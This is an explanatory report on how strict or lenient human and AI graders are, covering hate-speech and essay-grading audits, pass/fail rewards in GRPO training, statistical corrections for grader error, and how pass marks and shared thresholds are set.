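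Across 33 models, more capable ones flagged less readily, with a correlation of 0.52 between severity and a general index of capability. Capability leaves nearly three quarters of the variation in severity unexplained, and models from the same company could differ widely. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that newer training methods, the spread of reasoning models or better judgment could explain the trend.

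One threshold per model doesn't fully describe these graders. The models were more likely than their overall severity predicts to flag a comment when asked whether it was hate speech, but generally less likely when asked about dehumanization, violence or genocide. About 88% of both people and models labeled one comment about violence against disabled people a call for violence, but 75% of people and only 11% of models labeled it a call for mass killing. Thresholds also varied with the group targeted, as all nine models were more likely than expected to flag comments about Muslims and were generally less likely to flag comments about gay people.

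### Essay graders that change between versions

*LLM Judges as Raters* is an audit of AI essay graders. The researcher fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Twelve models from four providers each scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's ENEM exam three times. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays.

On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, the models' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human reference (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6). The usual check, correlation with human scores, doesn't reveal this 219-point spread, because the correlation was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve models. The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays and don't identify their markers, so the human reference is uncertain, but the spread between models doesn't depend on it.

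Severity changed with every new version tested:

| Change of grader | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All the models ran on one hosting platform, so changes in its software may have contributed. Agreement with people clearly changed in four of the five cases, although the researcher had predicted that only severity would shift. Someone who tracked only agreement could therefore notice a large change, but wouldn't learn its size or direction.

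The models' severity also depended on the scoring instructions. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones changed severity by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the model. Rewording the scoring guide barely changed the models' order of severity in Portuguese (Kendall's τ of 0.89) but changed it considerably in English (0.56). Averaging repeated scores of an essay made the result more stable but no closer to the human standard.

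In the audit, correcting for severity had no detectable effect on which models agreed best with people. Severity therefore seems to matter more for deciding whether an essay passes than for choosing a grader.

### Disagreement that severity can't explain

Equalising thresholds won't make AI graders interchangeable with people if the two groups judge quality differently. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared eight human raters with 17 AI raters on 1,600 news summaries. All of them scored coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance from 1 to 5. The team fitted separate Rasch models to the human and AI scores, so each set of quality estimates allowed for differences in severity within its group.

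The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.37. Much of the disagreement came from the choice of raters. The AI models were small, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, and five of the eight people were crowd workers. The rank correlation between the three human experts and the seven larger models was 0.69.

People and AI raters also found different judgments hard. Cong and colleagues called a judgment hard if raters' scores remained far from what the Rasch model predicted. By this measure, 75% of consistency judgments were hard for the AI raters and 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Checking a summary's facts against the article may be particularly hard for small models. The separate fits can't show which group was stricter overall, because each fit has its own zero point.

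### Pass/fail verdicts in group-based reinforcement learning

A grader's threshold has an unusual effect in group-based reinforcement learning, of which GRPO is the best-known method. For each prompt, the policy writes several answers and the grader scores them all. Training then compares each score r with the group's average r̄ and divides by the group's standard deviation s:

advantage = (r − r̄) / s

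Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. With pass/fail verdicts, r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If every answer in a group passes or every answer fails, all the scores equal the average, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

If a share p of answers pass, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when half pass. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) explains that the learning signal follows this variance when training uses raw rewards, but its square root when training divides by s. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves an exact version. For k passes among G answers, the update points from the failing answers towards the passing ones, with a coefficient of

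s = √(k(G − k)) / G

In a group of eight, this is 0.50 with four passes, 0.33 with one or seven, and 0 with none or eight.

The threshold determines p. Suppose the quality of answers to a prompt is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the grader makes no random errors.

| Grader's threshold | Pass rate | Variance | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 0.13 | 25% |
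| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.13 | 25% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.02 | 83% |

The graders with thresholds at −1 and 1 give equally strong training signals, but the lenient one trains the policy to avoid its worst answers, while the strict one trains it to produce more answers like its best. If average quality rises from 0 to 1, the strict grader passes half the answers and becomes more useful, while the lenient one passes 98% and provides little further training signal.

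*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) recommends steering training towards a 50% pass rate. Developers could do this by choosing prompts of suitable difficulty or, if the verdict comes from a numerical score, by moving the pass mark.

Another option is to use numerical scores. If one grader scores the whole group, subtracting the average removes any constant the grader adds, and dividing by s removes any stretching of the scale. Pass/fail verdicts lose this protection because the grader applies its threshold before the subtraction. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 as rewards. Ratings produced fewer groups with identical scores in seven of eight settings, and better average test scores in 10 of 16 comparisons. Chance alone would produce 10 or more wins about 23% of the time. The advantage was clearer with GPT-OSS-20B as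 the judge, where ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons.

Group averages also change what a grader's mistakes do. *Checking the Checkers* considers a grader whose error rates depend only on whether the answer is truly good. Subtracting the average removes the false-alarm rate and leaves the signal multiplied by

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The strict AI grader in Nechnech and colleagues' coding experiment recognised 52.2% of passing functions and 94.1% of failing ones, so J is 0.46. With KTO's fixed bar, its labels would barely have promoted correct code. Scoring answers against their group's average would still favour correct code, though the signal would be weaker than a perfect grader's. In a group with half the answers correct, the grader's strictness would lower the average to 0.29, so correct answers would score 0.23 above it on average and wrong ones 0.23 below.

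That fits the conclusion of *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which reports that this stage of training is robust to erroneous rewards. Its evaluation relied on stronger AI judges, so it could miss biases that they share with the graders used in training. The formula for J also fails if errors depend on something besides correctness. If a grader is more lenient towards confident answers, the group average can't remove that preference, because confident and hesitant answers appear in the same group.

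*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes replacing the group average with a fixed reference, so that a pass always counts as +1 and a failure as −1. Every group then gives a training signal, and the paper proves that learning from groups in which every answer failed raises the chance that at least one answer passes. However, the grader's threshold matters more again, because if a strict grader fails eight decent answers, training makes all eight less likely.

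### Changing the grader during training

Suppose a developer is training a policy to write essays, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader and a pass mark that half the essays reach. The developer then switches to Sonnet 4.6, which scores essays 133 points lower on average. If scores have a standard deviation of 180 points, close to that of the human scores in the audit, the pass rate drops from 50% to 23% although the policy hasn't changed. The share of groups of eight essays that give no training signal, because all eight pass or all eight fail, rises from 1% to 12%.

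Changing the grader also changes what training rewards. About 27% of essays would have passed under the old grader but fail under the new one, so training stops rewarding them and discourages them whenever another essay in the group passes. If the pass rate later returns to 50%, the developer might think the policy had only recovered from a setback, even though its essays had improved by 133 points on the old scale.

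With numerical scores, the 133-point drop would cancel within each group, as long as the same version scored all the answers. Any change in which qualities raise the grader's scores would remain.

The simplest protection is to keep the grader fixed. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), Tamber, Puri and colleagues did this by starting the judge and the policy from the same model and updating only the policy. Developers who rent a model from another company may not be able to do this. During the essay audit, the provider of Sonnet 4 reclassified the model as legacy, and the researcher lost access to it.

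A fixed set of test items can at least reveal a change. In the audit's simulations, scoring the same 20 essays with both versions of the grader detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

### Anchoring graders to human ratings

In tests that were not part of its original plan, the same audit examined whether a small set of human-scored essays could correct the graders. Subtracting each model's average error on 100 essays reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160, and using only 10 essays reduced it to 167. Fitting a slope as well as an offset reduced it to 154. Most of the error was therefore disagreement about particular essays, which subtracting a constant cannot correct.

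Correcting the offset made a larger difference to pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The errors were much more evenly balanced, but 26% of the verdicts were still wrong.

Developers can also put human judgments in the grader's prompt. Tamber and colleagues collected annotations from 599 people on whether messages written by AI agents leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task needed. They showed AI judges the annotations for two earlier responses to the same prompt before asking about a new one. Agreement among four judges, measured by Cohen's κ, rose from 0.47 to 0.71 on leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 on omissions.

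Judges can agree more without being more accurate, so the team also compared their verdicts with its own careful labels for 60 responses. When the judges saw annotations only for the other response to the prompt, their agreement with the team's labels on leaks rose from κ = 0.45 to 0.54. The human annotators' majority verdict reached κ = 0.62.

Using a judge given annotations as the reward raised the share of responses that neither leaked nor omitted anything by 8 to 15 percentage points in three small models. It did better than a reward model trained on the same annotations. The same kind of judge without annotations made the policy worse. However, the judge compared answers in pairs, which cancels its threshold, so the improvement must have come from better judgments of which answer was preferable.

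### Correcting pass rates for known errors

For evaluation, a developer may only need the share of responses that are truly good. If θ is that share, the grader's pass rate is

p = θ · sensitivity + (1 − θ)(1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, first published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, which passes 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones (*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*). If half the responses are good, it passes 60% of them, and the correction formula recovers the true 50%. Without correction, this grader overestimates the share of good responses when the true share is below 75% and underestimates it when the true share is higher, so the differences between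 models look smaller than they are.

Estimating the error rates requires responses that people have also labelled. With this grader and a pass rate of 30%, about 200 such labels would be enough for a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide, if the grader also judged a very large test set. Lee and colleagues tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena, where it reduced the average bias for all six models they tested. None of the seven AI judges they assessed on this data was accurate enough to beat averaging the same number of human labels, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

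The correction assumes that a grader's error rates are the same for every model's responses. But the strict crowd worker in the earlier example (a = 2, t = 1) approved 50% of the first chatbot's good responses and 88% of a better chatbot's. If half of the better chatbot's responses are good, a grader like this passes 45% of all its responses. The formula with the old error rates then estimates that 90% are good, which is much further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 45%.

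Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure with real graders. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points. The grader's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so a single set of error rates could not describe both.

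An alternative called PPI++ starts from the human labels for each model and uses the grader only to refine them:

θ = human pass rate + λ(grader's pass rate on all responses − its pass rate on the human-labelled ones)

When the grader is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies mostly on human labels. On the biology questions, the estimate correctly put Gemma ahead, but the 14.9-point lead was too large. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also compares the two approaches, and Fiedler cites its finding that PPI++ gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen formula. PPI++ needs new human labels for every model.

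Neither correction would help much in group-based training. Applied to individual verdicts, the Rogan–Gladen formula subtracts one constant and divides by another, and GRPO's advantage calculation already cancels both. The formula can estimate how many verdicts are wrong but not which ones.

### Mixing graders

Using several graders helps most when some are too strict and others too lenient. If the graders make no random errors, a majority vote has the threshold of the median grader, so it will be too strict or too lenient if most of the graders are. Eleven of the twelve essay graders scored below the human reference, and averaging all twelve would still leave scores 88 points too low. Averaging would limit the effect of a change in one model, though, since a 133-point shift in one grader's scores would move the average by only 11 points.

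*OSReward* (2026) found that most AI judges were lenient when deciding whether agents had completed tasks on a computer, although a few, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, were strict. Accepting an unfinished task made up two-thirds of all errors and at least 48% of every judge's errors. The paper suggests that telling judges to verify completion might help more than combining judges, but does not test this.

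Developers also combine AI judges with automatic checks. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a problem with adding their scores. If a program scores zero on a basic check, but an AI judge with a weight of 0.5 gives it 0.4 for partial merit, the program still gets a reward of 0.2. In a group where every program is broken, training would then reinforce the ones the judge scored highest. The paper recommends setting the judge's score to zero whenever the check fails, or using the judge only to choose between answers that pass.

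If different graders score different answers to the same prompt, subtracting the group's average score doesn't remove the differences in the graders' thresholds, and an answer can score highest because it went to a lenient grader. A developer can avoid this by having one grader, or every grader, score all the answers to a prompt.

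## When different thresholds should be kept, and who sets the bar

Differences between raters' thresholds are sometimes worth keeping, although corrections for severity treat them as a nuisance. Raters with different thresholds can together rank responses better than raters who share one, and a rater may be strict or lenient because of a considered view about how much risk is acceptable. Even after a developer has placed every rater on one scale, someone has to decide how good a response must be to count as acceptable.

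### What varied thresholds add

A rater who makes no errors sorts responses into two groups, those above the threshold and those below it. Four such raters with the same threshold produce the same two groups four times. Shan and colleagues worked out how much a platform gains by spreading the thresholds out. They measure quality as a rank from 0 to 1, so an item at 0.7 is better than 70% of items, and they rank items by how many approvals each one gets. For a random pair of items,

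score = P(correct order) − P(wrong order)

and ties count as zero. If all four thresholds are 0.5, two items fall on opposite sides half the time, and the raters order them correctly. Otherwise both items get four approvals or both get none, so the score is 0.5. With thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the items form five equal groups, which get zero, one, two, three or four approvals. Only items from the same group tie, which happens a fifth of the time, so the score is 0.8. With k raters, evenly spaced thresholds give the best score that counting approvals allows, 1 − 1/(k + 1).

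This result holds only if every item faces the same mix of thresholds. The next table shows the same score for four error-free raters per item. The random thresholds are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Thresholds applied to each item | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Four random ones, the same for every item | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0.67 |
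| Four random ones, drawn afresh for each item | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.59 |
| All at 0.2 for half the items, all at 0.8 for the rest | 41% | 50% | 9% | 0.32 |

Uncontrolled differences between raters resemble the last two rows. If a company sends each response to whichever four annotators are free, the variety in thresholds still helps, but some responses rank too low because they were assigned to strict annotators. If strict annotators judge one kind of response and lenient annotators another, the ranking is worse than if everyone had shared a threshold.

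Real raters make errors, which can also spread items out. With ten ratings per item, the best common scale Shan and colleagues found was imprecise and scored about 0.785. They proved that no common scale can score above 0.853, while ten evenly spaced thresholds score 0.909.

They also proved that replacing one noisy question with an easier and a harder one improves the ranking. Suppose each of two raters has a 30% chance of approving an item. The platform can instead ask one rater an easier question, which the item passes 60% of the time, and the other a harder question, which it never passes. The expected number of approvals is still 0.6, but the variance falls from 0.42 to 0.24.

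An adaptive version does better still. The first rater applies a threshold of 0.5. The next applies 0.75 if the first approved the item and 0.25 if not, and each further answer halves the remaining range. Four raters can then sort items into 16 groups instead of five, which gives a score of 0.94. With k raters, the score is 1 − 1/2^k.

To get this gain, the platform must rank items by the sequence of answers each one received. An approval followed by a rejection places an item between 0.5 and 0.75, while a rejection followed by an approval places it between 0.25 and 0.5, even though both items have one approval. If the platform only counts approvals, adaptive questions are no better than evenly spaced ones.

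The adaptive method is also vulnerable to rater errors. If the first rater wrongly rejects an item with a quality of 0.6, no later answer can place it above 0.5. Shan and colleagues don't calculate how quickly such errors reduce the gain. Waiting for each answer before asking the next question is slow, but collecting four ratings in two batches of two would still give a score of 0.89.

A developer who knows its annotators' thresholds could use the same idea by sending each response to one lenient, two middling and one strict annotator. This isn't possible with clicks from chatbot users, because normally only one user sees each response.

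A finer scale is another way to get several thresholds, since a five-level score shows which of four boundaries a response has passed. Kagrecha and colleagues give the example of two public policies, one on abortion and one on traffic, each with 60% approval. Opinions on traffic might cluster near the middle while opinions on abortion sit at the extremes, and a single good-or-bad question would hide this difference. But finer scores also bring back differences in how people space the levels.

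### When a threshold expresses a value

Experts can apply different thresholds because they weigh risks differently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes calibrating their use of the scales, then scored 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health, rating each response from 1 to 5 on eight criteria.

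The raters differed most on whether a response was clear enough about an AI's limits. Rater A's scores averaged 3.8 and Rater C's averaged 2.1. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. If 3 were the pass mark, Rater A would have passed nearly all the responses and Rater C at most 8%.

In an interview, Rater C explained that a response earned a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. This rater worried that a chatbot can't know how isolated its users are or whom they can consult. Someone who saw only the scores could have thought Rater C was clicking the same button without reading. Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More calibration would not settle this disagreement unless one of them changed their mind about what a chatbot should do for its users.

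A single threshold per rater may not describe these psychiatrists well. Rater C had the lowest average overall but gave the highest scores on the two criteria about harm. Jafari and colleagues interpret those scores as a sign that Rater C saw more danger, yet they also describe 5 as the best score on every criterion. If 5 meant the least harm, Rater C was the strictest about disclaimers and the most lenient about harm. The study can't show how common each view is among psychiatrists, because it had only three raters, or how consistently each rater would repeat a score, because they scored each response once.

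Not every unusual threshold expresses a value. Ghafouri and colleagues would treat an answer as a genuine preference if the person repeats it at other times and under other wordings, and if it predicts their choices and fits their related views. They examined 44 cases in PRISM in which one person scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as having no real opinion behind them, and only one as a genuine but unsettled view. Because the sample included only inconsistent ratings, it doesn't show how many annotators lack real opinions.

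A rater can also look strict after misreading the task. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, fitted simple rules to each annotator's labels in DICES-350, such as "unsafe if the chatbot changes the subject after a false claim". They found several reasons for flagging conversations that safety experts had called safe:

- Some annotators flagged conversations in which only the user had behaved harmfully, although the task was to judge the chatbot's response.
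- Others flagged responses that changed the subject or asked a follow-up question when they could have objected. The policy was unclear about both.

Annotators also differed by education. Most college-educated annotators flagged a response that suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice, while most with a high school education or less accepted it.

Subtracting a threshold from the labels would hide all these differences without resolving them. Misread instructions need rewriting, an unclear policy needs a ruling, and a difference in values needs a decision about whose view counts.

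### Three roles for annotators

Which differences a developer should correct depends on why it asked people to judge responses. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can have in training from human feedback. They can extend the developer's own judgment to cases it has no time to consider. They can give evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they can have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the chatbot should behave. The examples in the next table are Coyne's, and the last two columns show how each role applies to thresholds.

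| Role | Example | A strict rater's threshold is | What to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgment | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | An error, if the developer is more lenient | Departures from the developer's threshold |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | A bias | All differences in threshold |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Part of what the developer wants to measure | Who is in the sample |
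| Authority | Should the chatbot take a stance on a political controversy? | A vote | Misunderstandings and unequal influence |

Suppose equal numbers of strict raters (t = 1) and lenient raters (t = −1) judge a response with quality q = 0, and all have a = 1. If the developer uses their labels to measure quality, the estimate should be 0 after correcting for the thresholds. If the developer wants to know how much of the community approves, the answer is 50%. If the raters are judging on behalf of a developer whose own threshold is 1, the response isn't good enough. If they are voting, the result is a tie, and they need a rule for breaking it.

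OpenAI screened InstructGPT annotators by their agreement with its researchers, which suits a project where annotators are meant to apply the developer's own standard. Coyne quotes the researchers as writing that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The same screening would undermine a project that claimed to represent the public. Coyne warns that such a project could also make the annotators seem responsible for harm while the developer keeps control.

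Coyne argues that to give annotators authority, a developer should use a random or representative sample of the population and agree to be bound by their decisions. One objection is that annotators hired and instructed by a company can't be independent of it. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies, some of which supervise the governments themselves. The comparison is weaker where no law protects the annotators, because the company could dismiss them after an unwelcome decision. Thumbs-up clicks don't meet Coyne's conditions, because the users who click select themselves and don't know they are voting on the chatbot's standards.

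### Where "acceptable" begins

Correcting for severity puts raters and responses on one scale, but someone still has to choose the point on it where a response becomes acceptable. A corrected quality of 1.2 is neither a pass nor a fail until that pass mark is chosen. Testing organisations call this step standard setting.

Early specialists often treated a pass mark as something to discover, like the average height of a population. According to Cizek's *Setting Passing Scores* (1996), a growing number rejected this view after a debate in the late 1970s, when one critic called the decisions "judgmental, capricious, and essentially unexamined". Cizek compares standard setting to due process in law, where people reach a defensible decision by properly following reasonable rules. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, also reject the idea of a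 "true" cut score that a perfect panel would find.

Fisdap's *How to Set a Cut Score* (2015) describes the Angoff method as by far the most common for modern certification and licensing exams. A panel imagines candidates who are only just good enough to pass, and each panellist estimates what percentage of them would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the average of these estimates across all panellists and questions.

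For chatbot responses, a checklist could take the place of the exam. Suppose the panel estimates, on average, that a barely acceptable medical answer has a 95% chance of passing a check for accuracy, 70% for clarity, 70% for saying when to see a doctor, and 50% for completeness. Such an answer would pass an average of 2.85 of the four checks, so the panel would recommend a pass mark of three. Questionmark, a testing software company, describes a simpler version in which panellists only say whether a borderline candidate would get each question right.

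In the bookmark method, panellists receive questions ordered from easiest to hardest, based on difficulties that a statistical model has already estimated. Each panellist marks the last question that a borderline candidate would probably answer correctly, which usually means with a chance of at least two-thirds. In the Rasch model, a candidate has a two-thirds chance when their ability exceeds the question's difficulty by log 2, or about 0.69. A bookmark on a question of difficulty D therefore sets that panellist's pass mark at D + 0.69.

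A developer could sort responses from lowest to highest corrected quality and ask each panellist to mark the first acceptable one. The quality of that response would be a direct estimate of the panellist's threshold.

The panel only makes a recommendation, which the body responsible for the exam can change. Zieky and Perie advise policymakers to consider whether it is worse to pass a student who deserves to fail or to fail one who deserves to pass. They cite research suggesting that a panel have 10 to 15 judges. Specialists disagree about whether the panel should represent everyone with a legitimate interest or consist only of experts, and Cizek suggests choosing people who have such an interest and also know the subject.

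Some pass marks are relative, such as one standard deviation below the group's average score. KTO's bar is also relative when developers balance its weights. A relative bar rises as a chatbot improves, so it can't show whether the responses are good enough.

### Comparing the bars

A developer that knows the thresholds of a panel or a group of users can combine them in several ways. Suppose five users have thresholds of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 2, and judge without errors. Response quality follows a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last two columns show how often the bar is wrong for a random user and response.

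| Bar | Responses that pass | Pass, but the user would reject | Fail, but the user would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (0.2) | 42% | 10% | 15% |
| Median (0) | 50% | 13% | 11% |
| Strictest (2) | 2% | 0% | 45% |
| Each user's own | 47% on average | 0% | 0% |

Setting the bar at the median gives the fewest errors of any single bar, 24% in total. The median is also harder to manipulate than the mean. If the strictest user claimed a threshold of 4 instead of 2, the mean would rise from 0.2 to 0.6, but the median wouldn't change.

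The best single bar changes if one error is worse than the other. Suppose passing a response a user would reject is w times as bad as failing one they would accept. The best bar is then the lowest one that satisfies at least w/(1 + w) of users. With w = 3, the share is 75%, which gives a bar of 0.5 here. KTO's weights set a required share of approvals through a formula of the same form.

The strictest threshold lets any user veto a response. Oesterling and colleagues suggest something similar for safety rules. They found that majority votes overlooked some conversations that particular groups considered unsafe, and proposed adding those groups' rules to the majority's. The rules can only mark a conversation as unsafe, so every addition makes the combined standard stricter. This protects groups that a majority would overrule, but no group can use the rules to say that a harmless response should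 pass.

Shirali and colleagues considered how to combine users' rewards when a developer has only comparisons and wants one policy for everyone. They proved that only weighted sums of the rewards give a consistent answer, with the plain average as the natural choice. This excludes the rule of choosing the response that is best for its least satisfied user. Suppose user A's rewards for two responses are 0 and 4, and user B's are 3 and 1. The rule would select the second response, because its lowest reward is 1 and the first response's is 0. Adding 10 to both of A's rewards wouldn't change A's choices, but the rule would then select the first response, whose lowest reward would be 3.

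A developer could in principle solve this problem with good-or-bad labels by treating each user's threshold as the zero point, then looking for responses that nobody finds unacceptable. But this would work only if "barely acceptable" meant the same degree of satisfaction for everyone, and we can't tell from the labels whether it does.

### Personal bars or one bar

The table shows no errors for personal bars because it assumes that the developer knows every user's threshold and that each threshold reflects what the user wants. In practice, estimating someone's threshold can take dozens of labels, and someone who rarely presses thumbs-down may be polite rather than content with worse answers. A personal bar matters when a chatbot has to decide whether to answer, add a warning or refuse, but makes no difference when it simply gives its best answer.

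In those cases, safety is the main objection. A person in crisis may accept an answer that endangers them, and some answers harm people outside the conversation. Jafari and colleagues point out that a general-purpose chatbot can't know whether the next user is casually exploring ways to cope or is in acute danger. Shirali and colleagues accept that a single policy may be preferable where a shared notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. Developers can partly meet this objection by setting a common minimum for safety and letting users choose things like tone above it. An explicit setting would be better evidence of what a user wants than a threshold inferred from clicks.

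Setting a bar for each culture would need less data than setting one for each person, but people within a culture can disagree sharply. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic annotators scored chatbot responses for cultural appropriateness from 1 to 5. Each of the 50 most disputed responses received both a 1 and a 5. These responses were chosen for being disputed, so they don't show how often such conflicts arise.

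A single bar, by contrast, may match nobody's standard. Averaging the scores of Raters A and C for clarity about an AI's limits gives about 3.0, which is neither psychiatrist's view. Jafari and colleagues call such averaging a policy choice rather than a neutral calculation. One reply is that people can accept a compromise law that no legislator would have written alone, if the process was fair. That defence works for a bar that a panel debated and a responsible body adopted, but it is much weaker for an average that training software produced without anyone deciding on it.

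A single bar can also work badly across different uses. In Zieky and Perie's example, a university's English department needs students to be more fluent than its mathematics department does, so one compromise score may suit neither. Strict rules about disclaimers and referrals may drive away people who have little access to professional care, while looser rules may fail people in crisis. Developers can set separate bars for separate uses, such as a crisis service and a homework helper.

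For chatbots with no fixed use, Jafari and colleagues suggest that disagreement between experts should trigger human review or more cautious behaviour. The amount of review needed would depend on what counts as disagreement. In the five-user example, 82% of responses lie between the most lenient and the strictest threshold, which is far too many for people to check. Reviewing only those between the second and fourth thresholds would reduce the share to 38%.
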